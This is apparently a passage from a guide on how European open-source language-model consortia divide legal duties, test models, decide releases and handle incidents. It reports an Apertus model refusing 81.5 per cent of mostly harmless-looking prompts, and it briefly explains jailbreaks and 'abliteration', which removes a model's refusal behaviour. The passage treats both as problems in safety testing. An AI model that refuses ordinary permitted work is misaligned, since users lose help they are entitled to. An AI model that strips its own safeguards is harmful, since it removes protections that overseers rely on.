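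The hosts handle personal data differently. LUMI treats the user as the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, and itself as a processor acting on the controller's behalf. CINECA forbids users to load personal data without its written authorisation. Almost any large collection of web text contains personal data, so a consortium training on one should get that authorisation in advance. In the invented case, B's engineers would have broken a rule like CINECA's by loading the patient records that C had missed.

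### Joint control of personal data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree, in particular, on who informs people about the processing and who answers their requests. They can name a single contact point, but whatever they agree, people can exercise their rights against each of them. The patient could ask A to erase the record even if the agreement assigned such requests to C. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for the damage is liable to the patient for all of it. A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

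An organisation can be a joint controller without seeing the data. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice considered notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took while preaching door to door. It held that their religious community could be a joint controller because it had organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to the notes. By the same reasoning, A could be a joint controller of training data that only C handled.

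The court limited joint responsibility in *Fashion ID* (2019), where an online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Similarly, if C had collected the patient records years earlier for another project, A would have a good argument that it was not responsible for that collection.

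DESCA tells partners to sign a joint controller agreement, where they need one, before any processing starts. Its attachments do not include a template for one, so busy partners may put it off until after C has started collecting data. They can still be joint controllers without an agreement, because that status depends on what they actually decide together.

### When a funder or host becomes answerable

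OpenEuroLLM's disclaimer makes the consortium solely responsible for its publications. EU grants require a similar statement, so the consortium need not have negotiated this one with the EU. The standard wording in the Horizon Europe agreement is that the views in a publication are its authors' and that neither the EU nor the funder is responsible for them. Because this wording concerns opinions, it is weak evidence of who is responsible for a model, and an injured person has not agreed to it.

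The EU can be liable despite its disclaimers, because its treaties require it to compensate for damage its institutions cause in performing their duties. A claimant generally has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused the damage. Funding a project that later harmed someone would probably not be enough.

A funder takes on more risk when it helps to design the system. Poland's digital ministry, for example, commissioned PLLuM and is its provider. A public body can be responsible for software it never bought. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Lithuania's National Public Health Centre asked a company to develop an app for monitoring people exposed to the virus. The centre influenced which questions the app asked, but could not get the funding and never acquired it. The company published the app anyway, naming the centre in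 its privacy policy. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000.

In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a body that commissioned an app can be a controller if it helped decide the purposes and means of the processing, even if it processed no data itself and never agreed to the app's publication. The exception is if it expressly objected before the app became public. A funding agency that chose which patient records a model should learn from would be in a similar position. An agency that only asked for a model in 24 languages probably would not be.

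The German case *Kneschke v LAION* concerned private backers. LAION, a non-profit association, had built LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its description. German copyright law lets research organisations copy works for data mining, but not if they cooperate with a private company that has both a "decisive influence" on them and preferential access to their results. Kneschke pointed to LAION's links with Stability AI, which develops image generators.

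The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It held that whether research is commercial depends on the activity, not on how the organisation is funded, and LAION had given the dataset away. Companies could use the dataset to train their products, and some of LAION's members also worked for such companies, but neither fact made LAION's research commercial. Kneschke had to show that a company had decisive influence and preferential access, and he had not done so. In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal, relying partly on a general exception for data mining that applies regardless of who does the research. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

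The courts decided whether LAION could use a copyright exception, not whether Stability AI was responsible for LAION's work. A company that supports a consortium could still face other claims, especially under data protection law, where the Lithuanian centre could be a controller without receiving the app. But someone trying to prove that a backer directed a consortium would probably look for similar evidence, such as control over its decisions.

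A computing host that acts only as a processor is liable under the GDPR if it breaks the rules for processors or goes against the controller's instructions. If hackers copied the patient records from the centre's poorly secured disks, the patient could claim against the centre, whatever its terms of use. If the centre starts deciding for itself what to use the data for, it becomes a controller for that use. A centre can also be one of the partners, like the computing centres in OpenEuroLLM. If it signs the grant agreement as a partner, it shares joint responsibility for the technical work.

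### A responsibility table for the invented consortium

Suppose that A, B and C use the DESCA text unchanged and then list who has each duty. Their table might look like this.

| Duty | Owner | Who can veto | Who pays | Who takes over when the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and document the training data | C | Nobody | Grant | Nobody |
| Train the model and keep checkpoints | B | Host, for a breach of its terms | Grant and computing time | Nobody |
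| Test the model | Nobody | Nobody | Grant, if the project description includes it | Nobody |
| Approve the release | Nobody | Other partners can delay it on narrow grounds | Nobody | Nobody |
| Act as provider | Probably A | Nobody | A | Probably A |
| Answer requests about personal data | A, B and C | Nobody | Whoever receives the request | A, B and C |
| Handle complaints and incidents | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
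| Fix or withdraw the model | Whoever has the login | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever has the login |

Most of the gaps exist because the standard contracts were designed for research projects, which usually end with a report rather than a product that strangers keep downloading. Each of the three partners may expect another to answer requests about personal data. A seems clearly to be the provider, but it depends on records that B and C hold.

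Nobody takes over five of the eight duties when the grant ends. DESCA has clauses on confidentiality, liability and disputes that continue after the project, but none on maintaining what the partners built. The Horizon Europe agreement does not cover provisions for future losses or debts, so the partners cannot set aside grant money for future claims and have to fund them themselves.

A better version gives every duty one owner.

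| Duty | Owner | Who can veto | Who pays | Who takes over when the grant ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and document the training data | C | B, before training starts | Grant | A keeps the records and filter code |
| Train the model and keep checkpoints | B | Host, for a breach of its terms | Grant and computing time | B, for five years |
| Test the model | A | Nobody | Grant | A, for each new version |
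| Approve the release | A's vice-rector for research | B or C, on safety or legal grounds | Grant | The same person |
| Act as provider | A | Nobody | Partners, by share | A |
| Answer requests about personal data | A | Nobody | Partners, by share | A |
| Handle complaints and incidents | B | Nobody | Grant, then the reserve | B for five years, then A |
| Fix or withdraw the model | B | Nobody can veto a withdrawal | Grant, then the reserve | B for five years, then A withdraws it |

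The partners pay money into the reserve before the release. If they agree on €200,000 and split it by share, A pays €100,000, B €60,000 and C €40,000. It is important to collect C's part early because C is a start-up and may not exist three years later. For the same reason, C has no duties after the grant ends, and A gets copies of C's records and code while C's staff can still explain them.

This version gives A a lot of work, and another consortium might reasonably have B act as provider. A will also need help from B's engineers to answer some requests. Each duty should belong to a named post, since people change jobs, and each post should have a deputy.

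The partners should attach the table to the consortium agreement and state that the duties in the table's last column continue after the project ends. The agreement should also cover changes of ownership. If B sells its AI division in the third year, the buyer may get the checkpoints without taking on B's duty to fix the model. The agreement should bar B from transferring the checkpoints unless the buyer accepts that duty.

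## Testing the model and deciding to release it

A contract can make University A responsible for testing, but the university still has to decide which tests to run and what result would stop the release. The EU AI Act gives most consortia little help with either decision, because its testing duties mainly apply to models much larger than theirs.

### What the law requires before release

Under Article 53, the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and what the results were. The European Commission expects the provider to keep this documentation up to date throughout the model's life and to give it to the AI Office on request. But the Act does not specify which tests the provider must run or what score the model must reach. A provider that had tested only translation and arithmetic could probably comply by documenting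 those tests. A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to prepare the documentation.

The rules are much stricter for a model with systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and to assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful.

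The safety and security chapter of the Commission's voluntary code of practice explains how to test a model and decide whether to release it. The provider decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, and does not release the model if the risk is higher. It has to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It usually has to bring in independent outside evaluators, and it reports its findings to the AI Office, normally before the release. It also has to specify who oversees and manages these risks, which many consortia never do.

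A consortium may have to deal with these duties before training ends. Once a provider knows that its model will cross the compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that the model is not advanced enough to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

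BLOOM, Prelude and Apertus are all below the threshold, and their successors may be too. If OpenEuroLLM trains its announced 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, as it did Prelude, the training will take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The Act therefore doesn't require safety tests for most consortium models. Other laws help in part. Data protection law can require an impact assessment before anyone processes sensitive data, and a company that puts the model into a medical device has to test the device, but neither rule ensures that someone tests the model itself before it goes online.

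### What OpenGPT-X and OpenEuroLLM tested

In the German project OpenGPT-X, the grant agreement made TU Dresden responsible for testing from the start. The university offered its own computing cluster for the evaluation jobs (TU Dresden, 2024). Training ran on the JUWELS supercomputer in Jülich, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*, so the testers presumably did not have to compete with the training team for machine time.

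The researcher who designed the tests describes, on the personal page *opengpt x*, comparing every development snapshot with leading models so the results could guide decisions about data and design. This work also produced five benchmarks in 20 EU languages that measure reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024) reports that the consortium opened a public leaderboard in mid-July 2024 and released its model, Teuken-7B, in late November. The testing system was therefore in use at least four months before the release.

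Those benchmarks measure the model's capability, not its safety. The developers also tested for offensive language by giving the model text openings in several languages that can lead to toxic continuations. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports that the instruction-tuned version produced toxic text with a probability of 0.076 and an average severity of 0.152. Multiplying the two gives an expected toxicity of 0.0116. The figure for Bloomz-7B1, a small relative of BLOOM, was 0.0142, and the same calculation gives about 0.038 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Teuken did well, but the developers ran each opening only once, so they could easily have missed rare outputs. A toxicity test also doesn't show whether a model leaks personal data or gives dangerous instructions.

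TU Dresden was not fully independent of the model it tested, since OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* lists it as one of four developers.

OpenEuroLLM has a similar arrangement. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen says in its *OpenEuroLLM* that it leads the project's evaluation work and contributes to pre-training. According to the Tübingen AI Center's *OpenEuroLLM*, the Tübingen contribution focuses on training and evaluation. The institute was therefore probably in charge of testing Prelude, but the announcement does not credit individual tests to particular partners, and others may have run some of them.

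In that announcement, OpenEuroLLM ranks Prelude among the strongest of the open models it compared on multilingual benchmarks, such as Belebele for reading comprehension and Global MMLU for general knowledge. It also reports detailed evaluations in German, Norwegian and Finnish. It gives no safety results, only a warning that Prelude is neither aligned nor safety-filtered.

The team did run what OpenEuroLLM calls a "lightweight smoke test" on each checkpoint it uploaded during training. The model had to complete four simple sentences, such as one about the capital of France, in each of 36 languages. The 144 outputs could show whether a checkpoint wrote coherent text, but not whether it would repeat someone's medical record.

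Safety is nevertheless one of the project's goals. In *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, OpenEuroLLM promises more evaluation results in all official EU languages, including results on AI safety. Prelude's warning is not unusual among European base models. The Latvian company Tilde gave a similar warning when it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model it developed with Commission funding.

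### What the Apertus team tested

EPFL and its partners published a much fuller record of their safety work in their October 2026 technical report on Apertus 1.5. They first trained the models to behave safely in ordinary use, then ran standard benchmarks, and finally had people test every release candidate by hand.

| Test (per cent) | Better if | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
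|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: complies with harmful requests | Lower | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| BBQ: answers without social bias | Higher | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen: recognises toxic statements | Higher | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |
| PolyGloToxicityPrompts: writes toxic text | Lower | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| WMDP: answers questions on hazardous knowledge | Neither | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

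Both new models comply with fewer harmful requests than their predecessors, but they produce more toxic text on the multilingual test. The 8B model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests but 31.5 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On HarmBench, the 70B model complied with fewer requests than Llama 3.3 70B (39.2 per cent) but many more than Qwen3.5 9B (1.6 per cent).

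More refusals would not necessarily have made the models better. On a set of prompts, many of which only look harmful, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent over the later stages of training. The team notes that some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the final figure overstates the problem, but the model clearly became more cautious. This would have counted as progress under a release criterion based only on HarmBench.

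Refusals are also weak protection in an open model, because anyone with the weights can train them away. The team therefore tested "abliterated" copies of its release candidates, which engineers make by finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request and removing it from the model. If the copy still cannot help someone build a weapon, the model's safety does not depend on refusals.

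The abliterated copies produced realistic-looking weapon recipes, but the testers found none complete enough to follow at home and none that added to what was already on the web. They assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, and excluded biological and nuclear weapons because these need special equipment or components that are hard to obtain. This scope seems reasonable for models of this size, but a more capable successor would need a broader test. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The release candidates consistently warned users about harmful health advice in every language except Serbian. The team released them anyway, noting that they still did better than other models.

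Three outside organisations also tested the candidates. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland examined their usefulness to hackers and found it limited. The Spiez Laboratory looked at weapons, and the Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. The last two belong to the Swiss defence ministry, so they are independent of the developers but not of the Swiss state, which owns the two universities.

A month before the release, another 15 organisations checked whether the models were ready for practical use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault in the 70B model to a wrong setting. After sending a request for information to another program, the model could continue generating text, including a made-up response from that program. The team corrected the setting before release. The team's own tests had missed the problem, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test models early, even when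 the developers are careful.

The Apertus team treats one likely and severe risk as enough to block a release, however good the average scores are. Its safety and security lead reviews the manual tests and recommends whether to release the model, but the recommendation is not binding. The team keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help attackers, and provides the review report on request. Outsiders can repeat the benchmarks more easily than the manual tests because Hernández-Cano and colleagues released the evaluation software for the first version to support independent audits.

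### Whether a base model needs less testing

OpenEuroLLM presents Prelude as a research foundation for others to fine-tune. There is a reasonable case for testing such a model less than a chatbot. The model has no refusals to test, and its behaviour will change when someone trains it further, so the company that builds the final product is better placed to test it. Researchers also need unaligned models. They can use early checkpoints, for example, to study when an unsafe behaviour first appears during training. Waiting for a full safety evaluation would delay this work.

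But anyone can download Prelude and put it straight into a product. The warning on the page does not stop careless or malicious users. The Apertus team's reasoning also weakens the case for an exception. If a finished chatbot's refusals are easy to remove, the underlying model's abilities matter most, and a base model already has most of them.

OpenGPT-X was more cautious with its base model. It published the instruction-tuned Teuken for anyone to download but provided the base version only on request. Researchers can still get the base weights, and the project knows who received them, but it can't stop recipients from passing them on.

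A base model probably needs different tests rather than fewer. Testing its refusals would be pointless. Testing it for dangerous knowledge is worthwhile, but for a model with 9 billion parameters the result may not matter much, because stronger open models are already available. That reasoning does not apply to leaks of personal data. If start-up C's patient records are in the training data, no earlier model has revealed them, and a company that fine-tunes the model may not know they are there. The partners are best placed to find them, and they should look before publishing even a research checkpoint.

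### A release procedure

The partners should agree on the release criteria before training starts. By the time the results arrive, the partners will have used up their computing time and may have announced a launch date, so they will be tempted to accept a bad score. In the invented consortium, A's testers could give the model the beginnings of 10,000 documents from the training data and check whether it continues each one with the original text. The partners might agree that a single reproduced medical record blocks the release.

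A model that passes such a test may still be unsafe. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean trials, the model might still leak a record in up to 0.03 per cent of similar prompts, or 300 in a million. The partners should consider the expected number of users when choosing the number of trials. They should also set separate limits for each language, because an average over five languages could hide a failure like the one Apertus had in Serbian.

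Some tests should be withheld from the training team. If engineers adjust a model until it passes a benchmark, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The Apertus team used only three of its safety benchmarks to guide training and kept the rest for checking. A developer at Hugging Face told Linåker and colleagues that the company did the same with its SmolLM models and gave an unfinished version to several start-ups to try.

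The tester should not be part of the team that trains the model. In the responsibility table, A tests what B has trained, but A is also the coordinator and has to deliver the model to the funder on time. Its testers should therefore report directly to the vice-rector who approves the release, not to the project manager. For subjects such as weapons, where few universities have the expertise, the consortium should pay for an outside specialist.

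Outside testers need time as well as access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies have rarely given evaluators access more than a few weeks before a launch, and have seldom if ever let them see the training data or the model's internals. A consortium can do much better, because a tester at one of the partners can start with the first checkpoint and read C's filtering code.

The test report must identify the exact files the testers examined. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers nine companies that offer their models online and finds that outsiders could not fully match any company's published safety tests to the version it was serving. Matching tests to a version is much easier with open weights. The testers can calculate a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and put it in their report. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that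 it is the one the testers examined.

Before the release, the head of testing should write a short memo with the results, the hash and any criterion that the model failed. Each partner should state in the memo whether it agrees and, if it objects, give its reasons. The vice-rector then signs the memo by name. Recording objections protects the objector in any later dispute, and it forces the others to answer while they can still act on the objection. BLOOM's evaluation group had no such opportunity, and the only record of its disagreement is one ambiguous sentence on the model card.

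Requiring a signature only works if nobody can publish the weights without it. OpenEuroLLM's account on Hugging Face has listed 20 models, many of them experiments with different mixtures of data. Researchers need to upload experiments quickly, but a consortium should use a separate account for official releases. On Hugging Face, members with write access can change any of an organisation's models, so only two or three people should have it for the official account. They can upload the files privately, check the hash, and publish the files once they have the signed memo.

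### Who should be able to stop a release

Suppose A's testers find a patient record in the model's output. B has planned a product launch for the following week, and C needs a finished project to show investors. Both want to publish now and fix the problem later.

If the partners vote, B and C can outvote A, even though A is probably the provider and would have to answer to the Commission. If votes are weighted by share, the two sides could tie, because A has 50 per cent and B and C together have the other 50. If the decision must be unanimous, A could block the release, but C could also block a release during a later dispute about money. If the coordinator decides, the result depends on whether A's management listens to its testers or worries more about the funder's deadline.

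An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off and how much the voting rule matters. Each partner judges independently, with a 70 per cent chance of recognising an unsafe model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. A specialist tester, who has worked with the model for months, has a 90 per cent chance of recognising an unsafe model and the same chance as the others of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

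| Rule | Unsafe models it stops | Safe models it delays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 97% | 27% | One partner can hold out for unrelated concessions |
| Majority vote | 78% | 3% | Partners with little to lose can outvote the provider |
| Coordinator's decision | 70% | 10% | The coordinator has a deadline to meet |
| Tester's veto | 90% | 10% | One person can be wrong, or give in to pressure |

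Unanimity would be the best voting rule for stopping unsafe models if the partners judged independently, but B and C would mostly rely on A's test report. If the report missed the patient record, all three would probably approve the release, and the extra votes would add almost no protection. A consortium therefore gains more from a better tester than from a stricter voting rule.

The best arrangement is probably to give the head of testing a veto that applies only when the model fails a criterion the partners agreed on in advance. This stops the tester from blocking a release over taste, and makes it harder for the others to dismiss a veto as excessive caution. All the partners would have to agree to override the veto, so A could never become the provider of a model it considered unsafe. They would also have to publish their reasons on the model card. If the model passes the tests, the vice-rector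 still decides whether to release it, and B and C can still object on safety or legal grounds, as set out in the responsibility table.

A tester who blocks a release will be unpopular, and nobody will see the harm the veto prevented. The head of testing should therefore have a contract that lasts beyond the project and a salary that does not depend on the release.

### Early signs of failure

The most common failure is probably that each partner assumes another has done the safety tests. B thinks A's evaluation covers safety, while A has planned only to measure accuracy, and C believes its own filter has made safety tests unnecessary. An early sign is a work plan that lists safety as a goal but assigns no safety test to anyone. The coordinator can check by asking every partner to name the person who will test the model for leaked personal data. If the answers differ, or everyone names somebody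 at another organisation, the test will probably not happen.

Another failure is a schedule that produces test results too late to use. OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* gave the project's first models and its evaluation software the same deadline, 31 July 2026. Its final models and its evaluation report, which will cover regulatory aspects, are due on 31 January 2028. The testers may well finish much of their work before the report is due, as they did with Prelude. But if they find a serious problem in the last month, the plan leaves no time to retrain the model. A consortium should make the test results due at least two months before the release and announce a launch date only after it has them.

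Weights can also become public before anyone has approved them. This happens easily in open projects, where engineers upload checkpoints out of habit and regard the final version as the real release. OpenEuroLLM labelled its early checkpoints clearly and published them on purpose, so its partners may have agreed to this beforehand. Without such an agreement, an engineer who uploads a checkpoint makes the release decision for every partner. Before the first upload, the partners should carry out a shorter version of the procedure that includes at least the test for personal data.

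The hardest failure to notice is a release that differs from the model in the test report. Someone may change a setting after the tests or compress the weights to fit them on cheaper hardware. When OnPrem.ai compressed Apertus 1.5, storing its numbers in 8 bits made almost no difference, but using 4 bits in one part of the smaller model broke it. A broken model is easy to spot, but a compressed version that works well and refuses fewer harmful requests could easily go unnoticed. The testers should therefore repeat the main safety tests on every version that the consortium publishes itself.

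## Responding when something goes wrong

A model can pass every test before release and still reveal a patient's diagnosis in response to certain prompts. The partners then have to confirm the problem, limit the damage and notify the authorities, but the information and access needed for this are usually split between them. Some legal deadlines are as short as 24 hours, so a consortium that waits for the first report before dividing up this work will probably be late.

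### From the first report to closure

The model card should give one address for reports, and staff at two partners should monitor it. If only one person does, a holiday can delay the response by a week. The automatic reply should include an emergency phone number and ask people not to attach suspected child abuse images, because possessing them can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report them.

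One named person, the incident lead, then judges how serious the report is. In the responsibility table for the invented consortium, company B handles incidents, so the lead should be an engineer at B who can rerun the prompt and search the training logs. At this stage the lead only needs to know whether the problem is real and whether it could hurt someone soon, because finding out whose mistake it was can take weeks. Company A's data protection officer decides whether the law requires a notification, because an engineer may not know.

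The lead should be able to hide the model immediately, without a vote, and the partners can decide later whether to restore it. An unnecessary withdrawal deprives users of access for a few days, which is less harmful than an unnecessary delay, during which people keep downloading copies. Before hiding the model, the lead should save the exact files, the prompt and the relevant logs. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that such evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider notices an incident, so the logging has to be in place beforehand.

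A tells the regulators, and both partners warn users. A notice on the model card reaches only people who come back to the page. Users of Apertus 1.5 give contact details before they download it, so they can be warned directly. Sending them security warnings would be a good use of those details, and the open-source exemption probably allows it.

The lead closes the case by replying to the person who reported the problem and recording what happened, which test missed it and who will change what. EU data protection law requires controllers to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report.

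### The legal deadlines

| Law | Whom it binds | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Data controllers | 72 hours | Missing details as they emerge | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
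| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers | 24 hours, with more detail by 72 hours | 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the 72-hour report for a severe incident | National cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Hosting services, including repositories | No fixed number of hours | Reasons for any restriction | The person who complained and the uploader |

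The AI Act only requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the European Commission's words. The code of practice adds deadlines (summarised by the Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the law firm BCLP, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code allows ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights law. A leaked diagnosis probably falls under the 15-day deadline. These rules don't currently bind the makers of Prelude, Apertus or BLOOM, because their models are too small.

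The GDPR applies whatever the size of the model. A controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The European authorities take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a short investigation. The 72 hours include weekends. Some lawyers argue that a general EU rule on time limits guarantees at least two working days, but partners would be unwise to rely on that. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so partners should check which version is in force.

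It is debatable whether a model that repeats its training data has caused a "breach". The GDPR defines one as a breach of security, and in this case nobody has broken into a system. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, but the European Data Protection Board decided later that year that whether they do depends on the model. If a prompt reliably produces a real patient's name and diagnosis, the commissioner's argument looks weak for that model. The consortium should notify the authority and include its legal doubts in the notification.

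The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and any incident with a severe effect on a product's security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) shows that the first warning requires little more than the type of event, the product, its manufacturer and a title. The time limit for reporting starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty of such an event. As cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) pointed out in September, ENISA's reporting platform does not record that moment, so manufacturers need their own records to prove that they reported on time.

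This leak would probably not trigger the act, because a researcher who gets a model to print a diagnosis is not a malicious actor. An attack through the model files could trigger it. Some older file formats let an attacker hide a program that runs when somebody loads the model. If B sold an app that loaded such files and criminals used them to break into customers' computers, B would have 24 hours to send its first warning. This would apply only if customers installed the app, because the Commission's guidance does not extend the act to software that people only use remotely, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

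### Could a consortium be an open-source steward?

Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), supplying free and open-source software counts as a commercial activity only if the maker monetises it, so most model consortia are probably not manufacturers under the Act. The AI Act is stricter about free releases, which can make an organisation a provider. A university could therefore have to publish a summary of a model's training data but have no duty to report the model's security flaws.

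The act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial activities over a sustained period and ensures their viability. BCLP (2026) considers the definition broad enough to cover the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations, which look after widely used software.

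A consortium that exists only as a contract can't be a steward, because it is not a legal person. Its coordinator is a legal person, but a university that runs a three-year project and then moves on hardly ensures the model's viability. A foundation that employs people to maintain a model for years fits the role much better, as does a public body such as an EDIC. Hosting counts as support, but a repository that only stores the files doesn't ensure the project's viability.

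It is also unclear whether a model is a kind of product the act covers. The act defines software as "computer code", and weights are numbers. A model's makers could argue that the act covers only the scripts they publish with the model. An authority could reply that the weights and scripts form one product because neither is useful without the other. The scripts at least seem to be covered, so a foundation that publishes a model should not assume that it is outside the act.

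The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. The steward must also report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, and severe incidents that affect systems it provides for that development. For example, a foundation would have to report a break-in to its build server.

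Official descriptions differ on when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the duties of manufacturers and stewards together, under the September 2026 date, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page adds "once applicable" for stewards. The law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the European Union's *Art. 24 CRA* gives 11 December 2027. That date is probably right, because the early start applies to Article 14 and the stewards' duty comes from Article 24. Authorities can't fine stewards for any breach of the act, so a consortium that isn't a steward could follow the same rules voluntarily with little downside, and would gain a security policy.

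### What a repository must do

The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A valid notice explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location and normally includes the sender's name and email address, although people reporting child sexual abuse can stay anonymous. The service must confirm receipt, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" way, and tell the sender the decision. If it removes or restricts something, it must tell the uploader why. If it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities.

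Repositories don't have to search everything they host. They are normally not liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they lose this protection if they learn of it and fail to act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice containing a prompt that makes a model print a named patient's diagnosis might meet that test, but one claiming that the weights infringe copyright probably would not.

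These rules work better for a photograph than for a model, because a repository can delete one picture but can't remove one patient's data from a model's weights. It can realistically only hide the whole model, restrict who can download it or leave it up. The repository sends the reasons for its decision to the account holder, so the partners should make sure that the account's email address doesn't belong to someone who has left, such as a former student.

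### LAION-5B

The best-documented case of this kind concerns LAION-5B, the dataset of image links over which Robert Kneschke sued the association LAION. Stability AI funded its development, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The dataset's makers also included people from several universities and the supercomputing centre in Jülich (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, *LAION-5B*, 2022).

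There were early warnings. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove links to child abuse images but could not guarantee that it had found them all. In August 2022 somebody used Hugging Face to report an entry whose description suggested abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers answered that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. The Digital Services Act did not yet apply to most hosting services, but such a delay would be hard to call timely today.

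The AI researcher Alex Champandard found a similar entry and alerted David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who began an investigation in September 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search that relied mainly on PhotoDNA, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel concentrated on links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe and found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the images. They reported the links to child protection centres in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could.

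LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg rather than from Stanford, which had known of the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report, which fits LAION's account if a journalist sent the copy. The complaint seems fair, because if Stanford had warned LAION privately, it could have taken the links down before people learned from the news where to look. But LAION's own team had taken seven months to deal with an earlier report, so a private warning might not have prompted action as quickly as a call from Bloomberg.

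LAION lacked the expertise to clean the dataset alone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known material between February and April 2024, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION could compare these with its own images without opening any suspect links, because it had computed fingerprints for those images in March 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links. It removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. Human Rights Watch separately reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of these but removed all that it matched.

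If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with the old dataset could have found the illegal entries by comparing the two versions. It therefore used a stricter filter to remove about 65 million entries, which hid the illegal ones among millions of harmless ones. It published the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days after withdrawing the original.

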